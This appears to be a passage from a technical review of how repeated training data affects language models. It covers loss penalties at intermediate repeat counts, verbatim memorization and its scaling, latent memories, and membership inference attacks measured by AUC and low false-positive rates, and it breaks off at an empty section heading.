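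Hernandez and colleagues measured how strongly induction heads attended to the correct earlier token in repeated random sequences. With 3% repeated data, this score fell to the level of a model 1.47 times smaller on average, again a larger drop than in held-out loss. In one example, a two-layer model trained on unique text assigned a 68% probability to the token "ley" in "unDursleyish", since "Dursley" had appeared earlier in the paragraph. The model trained on repeated data assigned it 0.4%. The evidence about the heads is weaker than the evidence about copying. Their score fell disproportionately only when repeats made up a small share of the data, and a closer look at the two-layer model didn't show clearly whether its induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering.

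Later work has also changed the view of what induction heads do. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on other heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads alone harmed this ability about as little as removing random heads. Many of the more important heads had started out as induction heads, so early damage to induction heads could still affect this ability later, but neither study tested this.

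Repetition can help a model learn a general procedure. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a recall task that an induction head can solve. Making certain tokens recur across training examples roughly halved the time the models needed to learn the task, although too much repetition produced shortcuts that failed on ordinary examples. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) taught small models to multiply numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Models that trained on 600 million examples once each never learned the task. With 25 million examples used 18 times each and another 150 million used once, accuracy reached 92%. Each of these tasks follows a single exact rule, unlike web text, so the benefit may not carry over to ordinary pretraining.

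### The worst repeat count in larger models

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens regardless of size, so the smallest ones trained for far longer than developers would normally choose. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead increased the token budget with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web pages. Their standard budget was 20 training tokens per parameter, and they also tried budgets from a quarter of that to four times as much. In each run with repetition, 10% of the training tokens came from exact copies of randomly chosen documents, scattered through the rest of the text.

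At the standard budget, the 344-million-parameter model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, including 690 million from the pool. The pool therefore held 69 million unique tokens if each document appeared 10 times, and 6.9 million if each appeared 100 times.

Loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count. Across 25 combinations of model size and budget, the worst repeat count raised held-out loss by 1.0% to 4.2% over a run without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. Loss fell at higher counts, but often only part of the way back. Measured from whichever end of each curve had the higher loss, the median peak was 1.8%.

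The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 in the smallest model to about 155 in the largest. At that number, the pool of repeated data grew from about 50,000 tokens to 4.5 million, a 90-fold increase for a model ten times larger. The length of training had little effect on which number of repeats was worst.

A 3% rise in loss sounds minor, so Chudnovsky and colleagues converted it into wasted computation. They fitted a curve to their runs without repetition:

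L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C<sup>−0.317</sup>

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For any run with repeats, the researchers used the curve to find how much computation would have reached the same loss without them. The compute-equivalent loss is the share of the run's actual computation that would not have been needed. The 344-million-parameter model used about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.93. At its worst repeat count, the model did only as well as a repeat-free run with 67% of that computation, for which the curve gives a loss of 3.01, less than 3% higher.

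The worst-case waste was 19% for the 34-million-parameter model, 26% for the 153-million-parameter model and 33% for the 344-million-parameter model. Repeats made up only 10% of the training tokens, so the repeated text must have made the models worse at predicting new text, rather than merely failing to help. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers fitted three constants to only six runs.

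### Why the middle is worst

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, a much simpler method that estimates an outcome as a weighted sum of features. In their setup, the true outcome is exactly such a sum, but the learner has access to only m of the features. The hidden features still affect the outcome, so part of each example's outcome can't be explained by the visible ones. The learner chooses the weights that best fit its training examples.

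With many different examples, the quirks mostly cancel out. The quirks in copies can't cancel, because every copy of an example has the same one. The expected error on new examples is

error = H × [1 + tr(B<sup>−1</sup> (C<sub>u</sub> + r<sup>2</sup>C<sub>d</sub>) B<sup>−1</sup>)], with B = C<sub>u</sub> + rC<sub>d</sub>

H is the error that no choice of weights can remove, because the model has no access to the hidden features. The matrices C<sub>u</sub> and C<sub>d</sub> describe how much information the unique examples and the repeated pool, respectively, provide about each combination of visible features, and "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Repeating an example r times multiplies its influence on the weights by r, but it multiplies the variance from the example's quirk by r<sup>2</sup>. Using r different examples instead would multiply both by r.

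A small case shows how this produces a peak. Suppose there are 100 visible features, 9,000 unique examples and 1,000 further training rows filled from a repeated pool. Assume also that the examples are spread as evenly as possible over the features, and set H to 1. The formula then gives these values for the error added by wrong weights:

| Examples in the pool | Copies of each | Added error |
|---|---|---|
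| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.019 |

Training on two copies of 500 examples does almost no harm. There are far more examples than weights, so the model can't fit the quirks of any single example, and the unique examples have much more influence than the repeated ones.

When ten examples are each repeated 100 times, each one affects one combination of features slightly more than all the unique examples together do (10,000 versus 9,000). The fit therefore reproduces much of each repeated example's quirk and gets ten combinations wrong. Leaving out the 1,000 repeated rows would have added an error of only 0.011.

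When one example is repeated 1,000 times, the learner reproduces that example's quirk almost completely. But this distorts only one of 100 combinations of features, and the unique examples still determine the other 99. The damage is therefore greatest when the pool of repeated examples is small enough for the learner to fit each one closely but large enough to distort many weights.

Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the formula matched simulations with random examples. The most harmful pool was also larger when the learner had access to more features, much as it was larger for bigger models in their language model experiments. Regression has no attention heads, layers, tokens or gradual training, so a peak can arise without anything specific to language models. The result doesn't show that the peak in language models arises the same way.

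### Extending the result to larger models

The largest model in either study had about a billion parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues used one corpus, one model design and one fraction of repeated data, and ran each configuration once. They also repeated text exactly, whereas the web has many near-copies and reworded pages. Both teams chose the repeated text at random, but real duplication isn't random. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that documents with many copies in a filtered web corpus were likely to be higher quality than the rest.

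Chudnovsky and colleagues summarized the worst repeat count with a power law:

R<sub>peak</sub> = 2.31 × 10<sup>10</sup> × N<sup>−0.96</sup>

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula predicts that about seven repeats do the most harm. The developers of Soofi S and Olmo 3 planned about that many passes over some of their data, so the prediction would matter if it were right. But 8 billion parameters is more than 20 times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula. At about 62 billion parameters, the predicted number falls to one, which means no repetition, and for larger models it falls below one, so the formula clearly no longer makes sense. The researchers acknowledge this, and at that scale they treat the formula only as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows quickly. In their fit, the most harmful pool grows with the 0.93 power of computation, which is slightly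 slower than computation, although they describe the growth as faster. It does grow faster than the number of training tokens.

### Repeating a subset for its own sake

In both of these experiments, the repeated text was the same kind of text as the fresh data, so the model had nothing special to gain from it. But when developers repeat a small German corpus within mostly English training data, that corpus is the model's only source of German. Sedova and colleagues studied this situation in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. Loss on the scarce language or subject was often lowest after 15 to 20 repeats, far beyond the four-epoch rule for whole corpora. They attribute the difference to the constant supply of fresh text, which keeps improving the model and delays overfitting.

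The best repeat count for a valued subset falls with model size in some experiments and rises in others. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) fixed the subset at 100 million tokens and tried seven repeat counts, from 4 to 48, on models of 200 million and 520 million parameters. On medical papers, the best count tested was 12 for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, the subset and the training budget both grew with the model, and the best count rose slightly. This difference agrees with the whole-corpus results, in which a larger model tolerates fewer epochs mainly when its data doesn't grow.

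*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* also reports that replacing new mathematics data with two or four passes over a smaller set hardly changed the loss on scientific papers and news. Four passes is well below the range in which Chudnovsky and colleagues found the most damage. The higher repetition counts that Sedova and colleagues recommend are the best ones for the scarce subject itself, so a developer would still have to check how they affect copying and other general abilities.

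## Verbatim memorization and the number of exposures

A model that stores repeated text may predict other text less well, as the experiments on repeated subsets showed. It may also reproduce the stored text word for word, which is called verbatim memorization.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave the definition of memorization that many later studies use. They split a training passage into a prefix of k tokens and a continuation. The continuation is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given the prefix, produces it exactly under greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Most tests use a continuation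 of 50 tokens, or about 25 words in the data that Carlini and colleagues studied.

### Predictable text and near copies

Some matches don't come from memorization. Almost any model can continue a list of consecutive numbers, even if it never trained on that list. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%.

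The gap can be much smaller for code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 completed 1.6% of the tested Python functions almost word for word, while a reference model completed 1.2%. The reference model may have trained on near-identical code from another source, or the code may have been predictable. Either way, the 1.6% figure alone would greatly overstate how much the model memorized from that dataset.

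The exact test can also miss memorized text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Meta's Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, so it failed the exact test. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. With such sampling, the model would produce the exact text 14% of the time, and either the exact text or one of two close variants 36% of the time.

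### Facts and their wording

A model can learn a fact from a passage without being able to recite the passage. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied this difference with invented events, which no model could have learned about elsewhere. They had GPT-4o write a fact sheet for each event, then documents about it in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. They trained existing models on batches that were 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. They measured verbatim memorization by asking for the last 50 tokens of a document, and factual memorization by asking multiple-choice questions about the events.

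The models memorized the fact sheets fastest, but training on them improved the answers least, and training on the varied documents improved them more. Repetition may explain part of this difference, because the training set had only about 66 fact sheets and the models went through them far more often. The question scores also rose for events that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had left out of training, so they don't measure only factual memorization. The models must have learned something about how the invented stories usually go.

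*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with biographies. At high repetition counts, a model trained on reworded versions was better at supplying a person's details from the name alone than one trained on exact copies. Rewording a document before repeating it may therefore prevent recitation but make its facts easier to retrieve.

### Memorization before overfitting

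A model can memorize individual passages while its held-out loss is still falling, before any overfitting.

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) showed that stopping training at the epoch with the lowest held-out loss doesn't prevent memorization. They trained models on strings from artificial languages with fixed grammars. For each string, they estimated the lowest loss a model could reach by learning the language from other strings alone, and they counted the string as memorized if training on it pushed the loss below that level. Different strings crossed this threshold at different epochs, and some, often many, crossed it before held-out loss reached its minimum.

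The timing of memorization depends on how it is defined, though. When Ghosh and colleagues counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the most frequent of three test strings crossed it first, at epoch 6, and the rarest last, at epoch 12. Their own definition reversed the order, because a model can learn much of a frequent string from similar strings.

Research on natural language also suggests that overfitting is not the whole explanation. According to a survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Tirumala and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models memorize more text and do so faster, and that overfitting could not fully account for this.

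### How exposures add up

Each time a model trains on a passage, the passage's exact tokens become slightly more probable. Training on other text then changes the same parameters and undoes some of that increase. Xiong and colleagues report that models tend to forget examples from early in training unless they see them again. A passage becomes extractable when repeated exposures raise its probability faster than the training in between lowers it.

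A small rise in the probability of each token can make the whole passage far more likely, because the probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has probability q, the chance of sampling all of them is q<sup>50</sup>, or e<sup>−50L</sup>, where L is the average loss per token.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Chance of all 50 tokens |
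|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 1 in 1,100 trillion |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 0.871 | 0.138 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 in 194 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 3 in 5 |

Raising the probability of each token from 0.80 to 0.95 makes the passage more than 5,000 times as likely. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its probability is above the threshold in the third row. If every correct token has a probability of 0.90, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage, but random sampling does so only about once in 194 attempts.

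The same arithmetic shows why forgetting matters. As an invented example, suppose a passage has a loss of 0.22 per token, each exposure lowers the loss by 0.06, and the training after each exposure raises it by 0.02. After four such cycles the loss is 0.06, and the chance of reproducing 50 tokens has risen from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 20. If the later training raises the loss by 0.05 each time, the chance rises to only about 1 in 8,000.

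Held-out loss may not reflect any of this, and even the average training loss would barely change if the model memorized one passage in a corpus of billions of tokens.

### The relations of 2022

Carlini and colleagues were the first to measure these effects across a whole training set. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of text. Because most passages have few duplicates, they chose passages to cover a range from two to about 900 occurrences. Memorization followed three log-linear relations. In each, multiplying a quantity by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of percentage points to memorization.

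First, a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages, or about six points for each doubling in size. Larger models have more capacity to store text, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that this capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, even for data with no patterns to learn.

The models rarely reproduced passages that had only a few copies in the training data, and the rate of reproduction rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. It also rose with prompt length. The largest model completed 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt, so a short prompt can fail to reveal text that the model has stored. These percentages apply to a sample chosen to contain many duplicates. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorized at least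 1% of the Pile as a whole.

Counts of duplicates in an existing corpus are too low. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that an exact search misses a copy with a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place. Frequently copied text also differs from other text. Licences and notices are both common and formulaic, so it is hard to tell whether a model memorized them because they were repeated or because they were easy to memorize. Repeated text isn't always memorized, either. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) describes passages that occur more than five times in the Pile but that models trained on it still can't complete. To separate the effect of exposure from the effect of the text, researchers need an experiment in which they choose what to repeat.

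### Repeated Wikipedia pages and models of up to 405 billion parameters

In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on much larger models. They used seven pretrained models, from TinyLlama with 1 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. They randomly divided long English Wikipedia pages into four groups of 200, then trained each model on one group once, a second group four times and a third group six times, keeping the last group as a control. They then prompted each model with the beginning of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly.

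After six passes, the models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the pages on average. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models had memorized 47% and 67%. They had memorized about 5% of the pages they trained on only once. Singh and colleagues call this "catastrophic memorization" and argue that even perfect deduplication may not prevent leaks in models above a certain size.

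However, the single pass was probably not the model's first exposure to the page. Wikipedia was already in the Llama 3.1 pretraining data, and nobody outside Meta knows how many times. The experiment shows the effect one more pass can have on a large model that may already have trained on the page. The experiment also concentrated the repeats in the last 50 updates of a short run, so the model had little time to forget them. Six passes spread over a full pretraining run could have a weaker effect.

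The 405-billion-parameter model reproduced more than 10% of the control pages before any extra training. The smaller models in its family did not, although their data had also included Wikipedia. With extra passes, the largest model's memorization increased more slowly than that of the 70-billion-parameter models. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because they used the same training settings for every size. They also ran the largest model only once. When they repeated the experiments with the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective, memorization fell to about the level of the control pages.

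### Planting passages during pretraining

Hubble avoids the problem of unknown earlier exposures. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, on either 100 or 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. They removed any existing copies of the book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts they planned to study, then planted these texts in the data, choosing at random whether each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. For comparison, they trained matching models without the planted text.

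The models memorized a text better the more often it appeared, and the larger model needed fewer copies. The number needed also depended on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably lower the loss on that passage, but exact reproduction didn't increase until 16. This fits the arithmetic above, since a passage can become much more probable before a model is likely to reproduce it in full.

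The planted text made up at most 0.08% of the training data, and the models did as well on general benchmarks as those trained without it. In another experiment, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same books, with excerpts repeated up to 128 times. One model always read the text from left to right. The other read each excerpt with a section moved from the middle to the end, and the section changed with every repeat. The two models had nearly identical benchmark scores, but 3,279 of the tested 32-token spans were extractable from the first and 2,230 from the second. Both experiments count against premise 2, because models with equal scores on general tests can differ substantially in how much training text they reproduce.

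#### More text between the copies

Hubble also separates the effect of repetition from that of longer training. Its 500-billion-token corpus contained the same planted copies as its 100-billion-token corpus, but five times as much other text. On nearly all tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in models trained for longer on this additional new text.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, but the number of passes over the corpus also matters. Training on an entire corpus four times leaves each passage's share of the training tokens unchanged, so by relative frequency alone the extra epochs would add no risk. In the FictionalQA experiments, the invented documents made up 5% of the training text throughout, yet the models still memorized them as the number of passes grew. A larger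 corpus can dilute a fixed number of copies, but repeating the corpus adds copies at the same rate as it adds other text.

#### Early and late copies

Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of timing by training more 1-billion-parameter models and planting the texts only during certain parts of the run. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Placing them all in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them over the whole run. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early. Some developers repeat their best data at the end of training, as the Apertus team did with its code, which is when repeated text is most likely to remain extractable.

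#### Test questions in the training data

In Hubble, models trained on 100 billion tokens answered questions from three common benchmarks, PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, more accurately when the training data included a single copy of the question and its answer. The models mostly did no better on other questions from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, they did worse on questions that Wei and colleagues had not added to the training data.

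The gain also depended on wording and format. After training on WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form, the model became less accurate on the fill-in-the-blank versions as the number of copies rose. Training on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't help it answer the originals. Changing a test's format is one way to check whether a good score comes from memorized answers. Memorization could also raise scores on published safety tests, although Hubble did not include any.

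### Complex text that appears once

Random passages that appear only once in the training data are rarely extractable, but there are exceptions. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for them in Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two open models whose full training data is public. They selected sequences that appeared once in deduplicated data and were hard to compress, since personal or secret information is more likely to resemble such sequences than boilerplate. They gave the model 32 tokens from a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the actual next 64 tokens.

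The vast majority of sequences never came close to being memorized. A few appeared to be absent at one point in training but came back later without further exposure. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. For example, some outputs needed more than 50 edits to match the training sequence at step 10,000, but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps.

Duan and colleagues suggest that later training acts on a stored sequence like random noise, sometimes hiding it and sometimes revealing it. To test this, they made 200 copies of the model from step 10,000, each with small random changes to its parameters, and kept the output closest to the original text. This recovered many of the latent sequences, but not sequences that the model had never memorized or had not yet trained on. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the latent sequences, but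 their loss was clearly lower than the loss on the other sequences. A developer who checks only for exact reproduction could therefore miss latent sequences that a check of the loss might detect.

It is less clear that the models learned these sequences from a single exposure. Two of Duan and colleagues' printed examples are an automatic message from an Ubuntu chat channel and a website disclaimer, and both kinds of text exist in many similar versions. Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis without sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but shorter overlaps could remain. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, says that apparent memorization after one exposure is often the reconstruction of a template or a common pattern. It also cites experiments from 2024 in which true memorization required repetition. The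 latent sequences are good evidence that exact tests can miss stored text, but weaker evidence that one exposure is enough to store it.

### Predicting what a model will memorize

If memorization depends on the text as well as on the number of exposures, developers might be able to identify risky passages before training. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, tried this for fine-tuning. They trained each model for one epoch on a million sequences from one of six sources and recorded which 50-token continuations it could reproduce afterward, excluding those it could already reproduce. For Pythia-1.4B, the memorized share ranged from 0.015% for web text to 4.6% for a collection of company emails.

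They then trained a classifier to predict these results from measurements of the model before fine-tuning. The measurements included how compressible a sequence was, how well the model already predicted it, and how far its loss fell after a single trial update. The classifier's AUC was at least 0.9 in most cases. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen memorized sequence above a randomly chosen unmemorized one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

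A high AUC still allows many false alarms when memorization is rare. In web text, the top-ranked 0.1% of sequences contained 62% of those that Pythia-1.4B memorized, but only about 6% of that group were memorized. False alarms matter less if a developer can tolerate deleting some text that the model would not have memorized. Removing the top-ranked 10% of a code dataset cut Qwen-2.5 1.5B's memorization rate from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. Across the datasets tested this way, removing text had little effect on benchmark accuracy.

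In these experiments, a model could see the same fragment of text many times in one epoch. Borkar and colleagues compared memorized sequences with others that the model found equally easy to learn, and counted how often eight-token fragments of their endings appeared elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. For one group of mathematical texts, the median count was 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the others. For the company emails, this pattern appeared only when the researchers counted longer fragments. Much of the memorization in a single epoch therefore seems to come from repetition within the dataset.

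### Copyright

Verbatim memorization may also determine whether a model is legally a copy of the works it trained on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two conflicting rulings from November 2025. A court in Munich held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, which had appeared in its output, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs at issue. US courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Under that test, training on a book several more times could mean that a model legally contains a copy of it, even if the model's benchmark scores stayed the same. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants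 in some of the cases discussed, including Meta and Anthropic.

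## Membership inference and the exposure of personal data

Membership inference is the attempt to judge from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. It can succeed even if the model never recites the record. Membership alone can be sensitive information. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on the notes of its HIV patients, anyone who can show that a particular person's notes were used learns that person's diagnosis. Zhang, Bertran and Roth (2024), in *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference*, trace the idea to a 2008 study that showed how to tell whether a mixture of many people's DNA included a particular person's.

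An attacker needs a copy of the record, or a good guess at it, to run a membership inference test. Extraction is a different threat because it gives attackers text they did not already have. Auditors also use membership inference, for example to check whether a developer trained on copyrighted books or benchmark questions.

### Comparison with reference models

The simplest test measures the model's loss on the record, since models usually predict text better if they trained on it. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A model that never trained on a standard legal notice still has a low loss on it, and a model may have a high loss on a list of random serial numbers that was in its training data.

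Reference models correct for this. The attacker trains other models on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and notes the loss that each one assigns to the record. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), one of the strongest methods, fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and calculates

Λ = p<sub>in</sub>(ℓ) / p<sub>out</sub>(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the target model's loss on the record, and p<sub>in</sub> and p<sub>out</sub> are the heights of the two curves at that loss. Suppose the loss averages 2.95 in reference models that trained on the record and 3.00 in those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.92, Λ is about 3, so this loss is about three times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. Without the reference models for comparison, a loss of 2.92 would be very little evidence either way.

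### AUC and confident identification

Researchers usually summarize an attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. AUC covers the whole ranking, but a person whose data is at risk has more reason to worry about whether an attacker can confidently identify their record. Researchers measure this with the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack catches when they set its threshold to wrongly flag only a small share of non-members, often 1%.

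The two measures can give very different results. An attack that identified 1% of members with certainty and guessed at random about everyone else would have an AUC of only 0.505, even though it fully exposed the people in that 1%.

The opposite can also happen, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, found with OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining and replaced a small part of the data with new documents. They matched each document with a similar one and tossed a coin to decide which of the two to insert. The institute's released model had trained on the same data apart from these replacements, so it was a nearly perfect reference. After a single exposure, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the attack caught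 only 3.8% of the members. (Refining the score and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%.)

If someone used the basic version to check 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 were in the training data, it would flag about 38 members and 990 non-members, so fewer than 4% of the flagged documents would be members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also reports that LiRA's precision falls well below earlier estimates when members are rare and training discourages overfitting, although its ranking remains informative.

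### Early results on epochs

For several years it was unclear whether membership inference worked on pretrained language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one that studied latent memories) tested five attacks on the Pythia models. AUC stayed below 0.6 for nearly every type of text, where 0.5 is chance. Some earlier attacks had succeeded because the non-member texts were written after the model's training data ended, so an attack could do well by telling new text from old.

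Duan and colleagues gave two main explanations for the poor results. The first was that non-members share much of their wording with the training data. In the held-out Wikipedia articles, for example, about a third of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training set. The second was that the models had trained on a very large dataset for only about one epoch.

To test the effect of epochs, they attacked 2.8-billion-parameter models from Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, the source of the four-epoch rule. Each model had trained on 55 billion tokens in total, over one to 14 epochs. AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of epochs.

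A second test, on a model called SILO, gave mixed results. On HackerNews discussions from its training data, AUC rose over the first few epochs and then leveled off or fell. On mathematics problems, it fell as the epochs increased. Duan and colleagues could only speculate about the reasons. Each source made up less than 6% of the training data, and problems consisting mostly of digits and symbols may be hard to memorize individually. The test also compared successive stages of one training run, so the model had trained for longer at each higher epoch count.

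None of these attacks used reference models trained for the purpose. The one attack that compared the target model with another used an existing model whose training data overlapped with the target's. Weak results could therefore be due to poor attacks rather than to models revealing little about their training data.

### Two epochs with the same amount of training

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this possibility by running LiRA at a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text from C4. They drew each training set at random from a pool twice its size, so members and non-members were the same kind of text. When models were trained for one epoch on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of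 data, LiRA did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size.

Another experiment changed the number of epochs but kept the total number of training tokens the same. The attack had an AUC of 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained for one epoch on about 2.2 million texts, and 0.744 against an identical model trained for two epochs on half of those texts.

This result counts against premise 2 (that models with equal held-out loss are otherwise alike). Training for two epochs is well within the range usually considered harmless. The texts averaged about 400 tokens, so the model that repeated its data had about 440 million unique tokens, or ten per parameter. For two epochs at that ratio, Chai and Xiong's law predicts an excess loss of about 0.0017 bits per byte, which they would treat as noise. A developer comparing the two models by held-out loss would probably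 consider them equal, even though one reveals noticeably more about which texts it trained on.

The smaller dataset explains little of the increase. After the first pass over half the texts, AUC was 0.628, almost the same as after one pass over all of them. Most of the rise came during the second pass. The control is imperfect because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, changes during a run.

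The learning rate also complicates Hayes and colleagues' longer experiment, in which they trained a 140-million-parameter model on 7 million texts for ten epochs. AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. But a model of the same size whose training was planned for a single epoch had an AUC of about 0.68, and they attribute the difference between the two one-epoch figures to the learning rates. The ten-epoch model's final AUC was about 0.12 higher than the single-epoch model's, roughly half the 0.22 increase during the ten-epoch run.

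The risk increased much faster with less data. When the same 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 texts, AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. After 13 epochs, the attack was nearly perfect. This dataset contained only about 1.5 unique tokens per parameter, so the results apply better to repeating a small collection than a full pretraining corpus.

With the dataset fixed at 8.3 million texts, the attack also identified more members as the models grew, but there was no consistent trend when the data grew in proportion to the model. Chai and Xiong's loss results follow a similar pattern.

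### Confident identification after more exposures

The rise in AUC after the second epoch means that members became easier to distinguish from non-members on average, but there is no sign that an attacker could identify more of them with near certainty. At low false-positive rates, Hayes and colleagues saw no significant improvement between the first and second epochs of the two-epoch run, and at the lowest rates the attack did worse after the second epoch. In the ten-epoch run, later epochs also gave lower true-positive rates than earlier ones once the false-positive rate was low enough.

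The results at low false-positive rates are less reliable than the AUC figures because they depend on a small number of texts. When Hayes and colleagues repeated some of their one-epoch experiments with different random seeds, the true-positive rate varied most at the lowest false-positive rates. Decisions about individual texts were also unstable. On average, the attack recognized a text as a member in only 54% of the models that had trained on it. The conference version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025), reports that many decisions were statistically no different from a coin flip, so an attacker's correct answer about one person may be luck.

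Banaei and colleagues found that a membership inference attack identified documents more confidently as exposures increased. They inserted some scientific papers into the training data up to 32 times, and the effect on the model's predictions grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. The attack began to identify most members at a 1% false-positive rate somewhere between four and eight exposures.

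Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents averaging about 5,400 tokens, so each one gave the attack far more evidence than a 400-token web text. They also tested well over two exposures and used a closer reference model than a real attacker could obtain. However, one trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well. A document also receives four to eight exposures when a developer repeats a whole corpus that many times, although Banaei and colleagues repeated only selected papers among otherwise fresh text.

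An attacker who has many documents from one source can test whether a model trained on the collection without being sure about any single document. With 13 matched pairs, each with one inserted and one held-out document, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Most of the evidence also remained after later training. After the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used to turn OLMo 2 into a chat assistant, the model retained 89% of the average effect of a single exposure.

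### Detecting membership and extracting text

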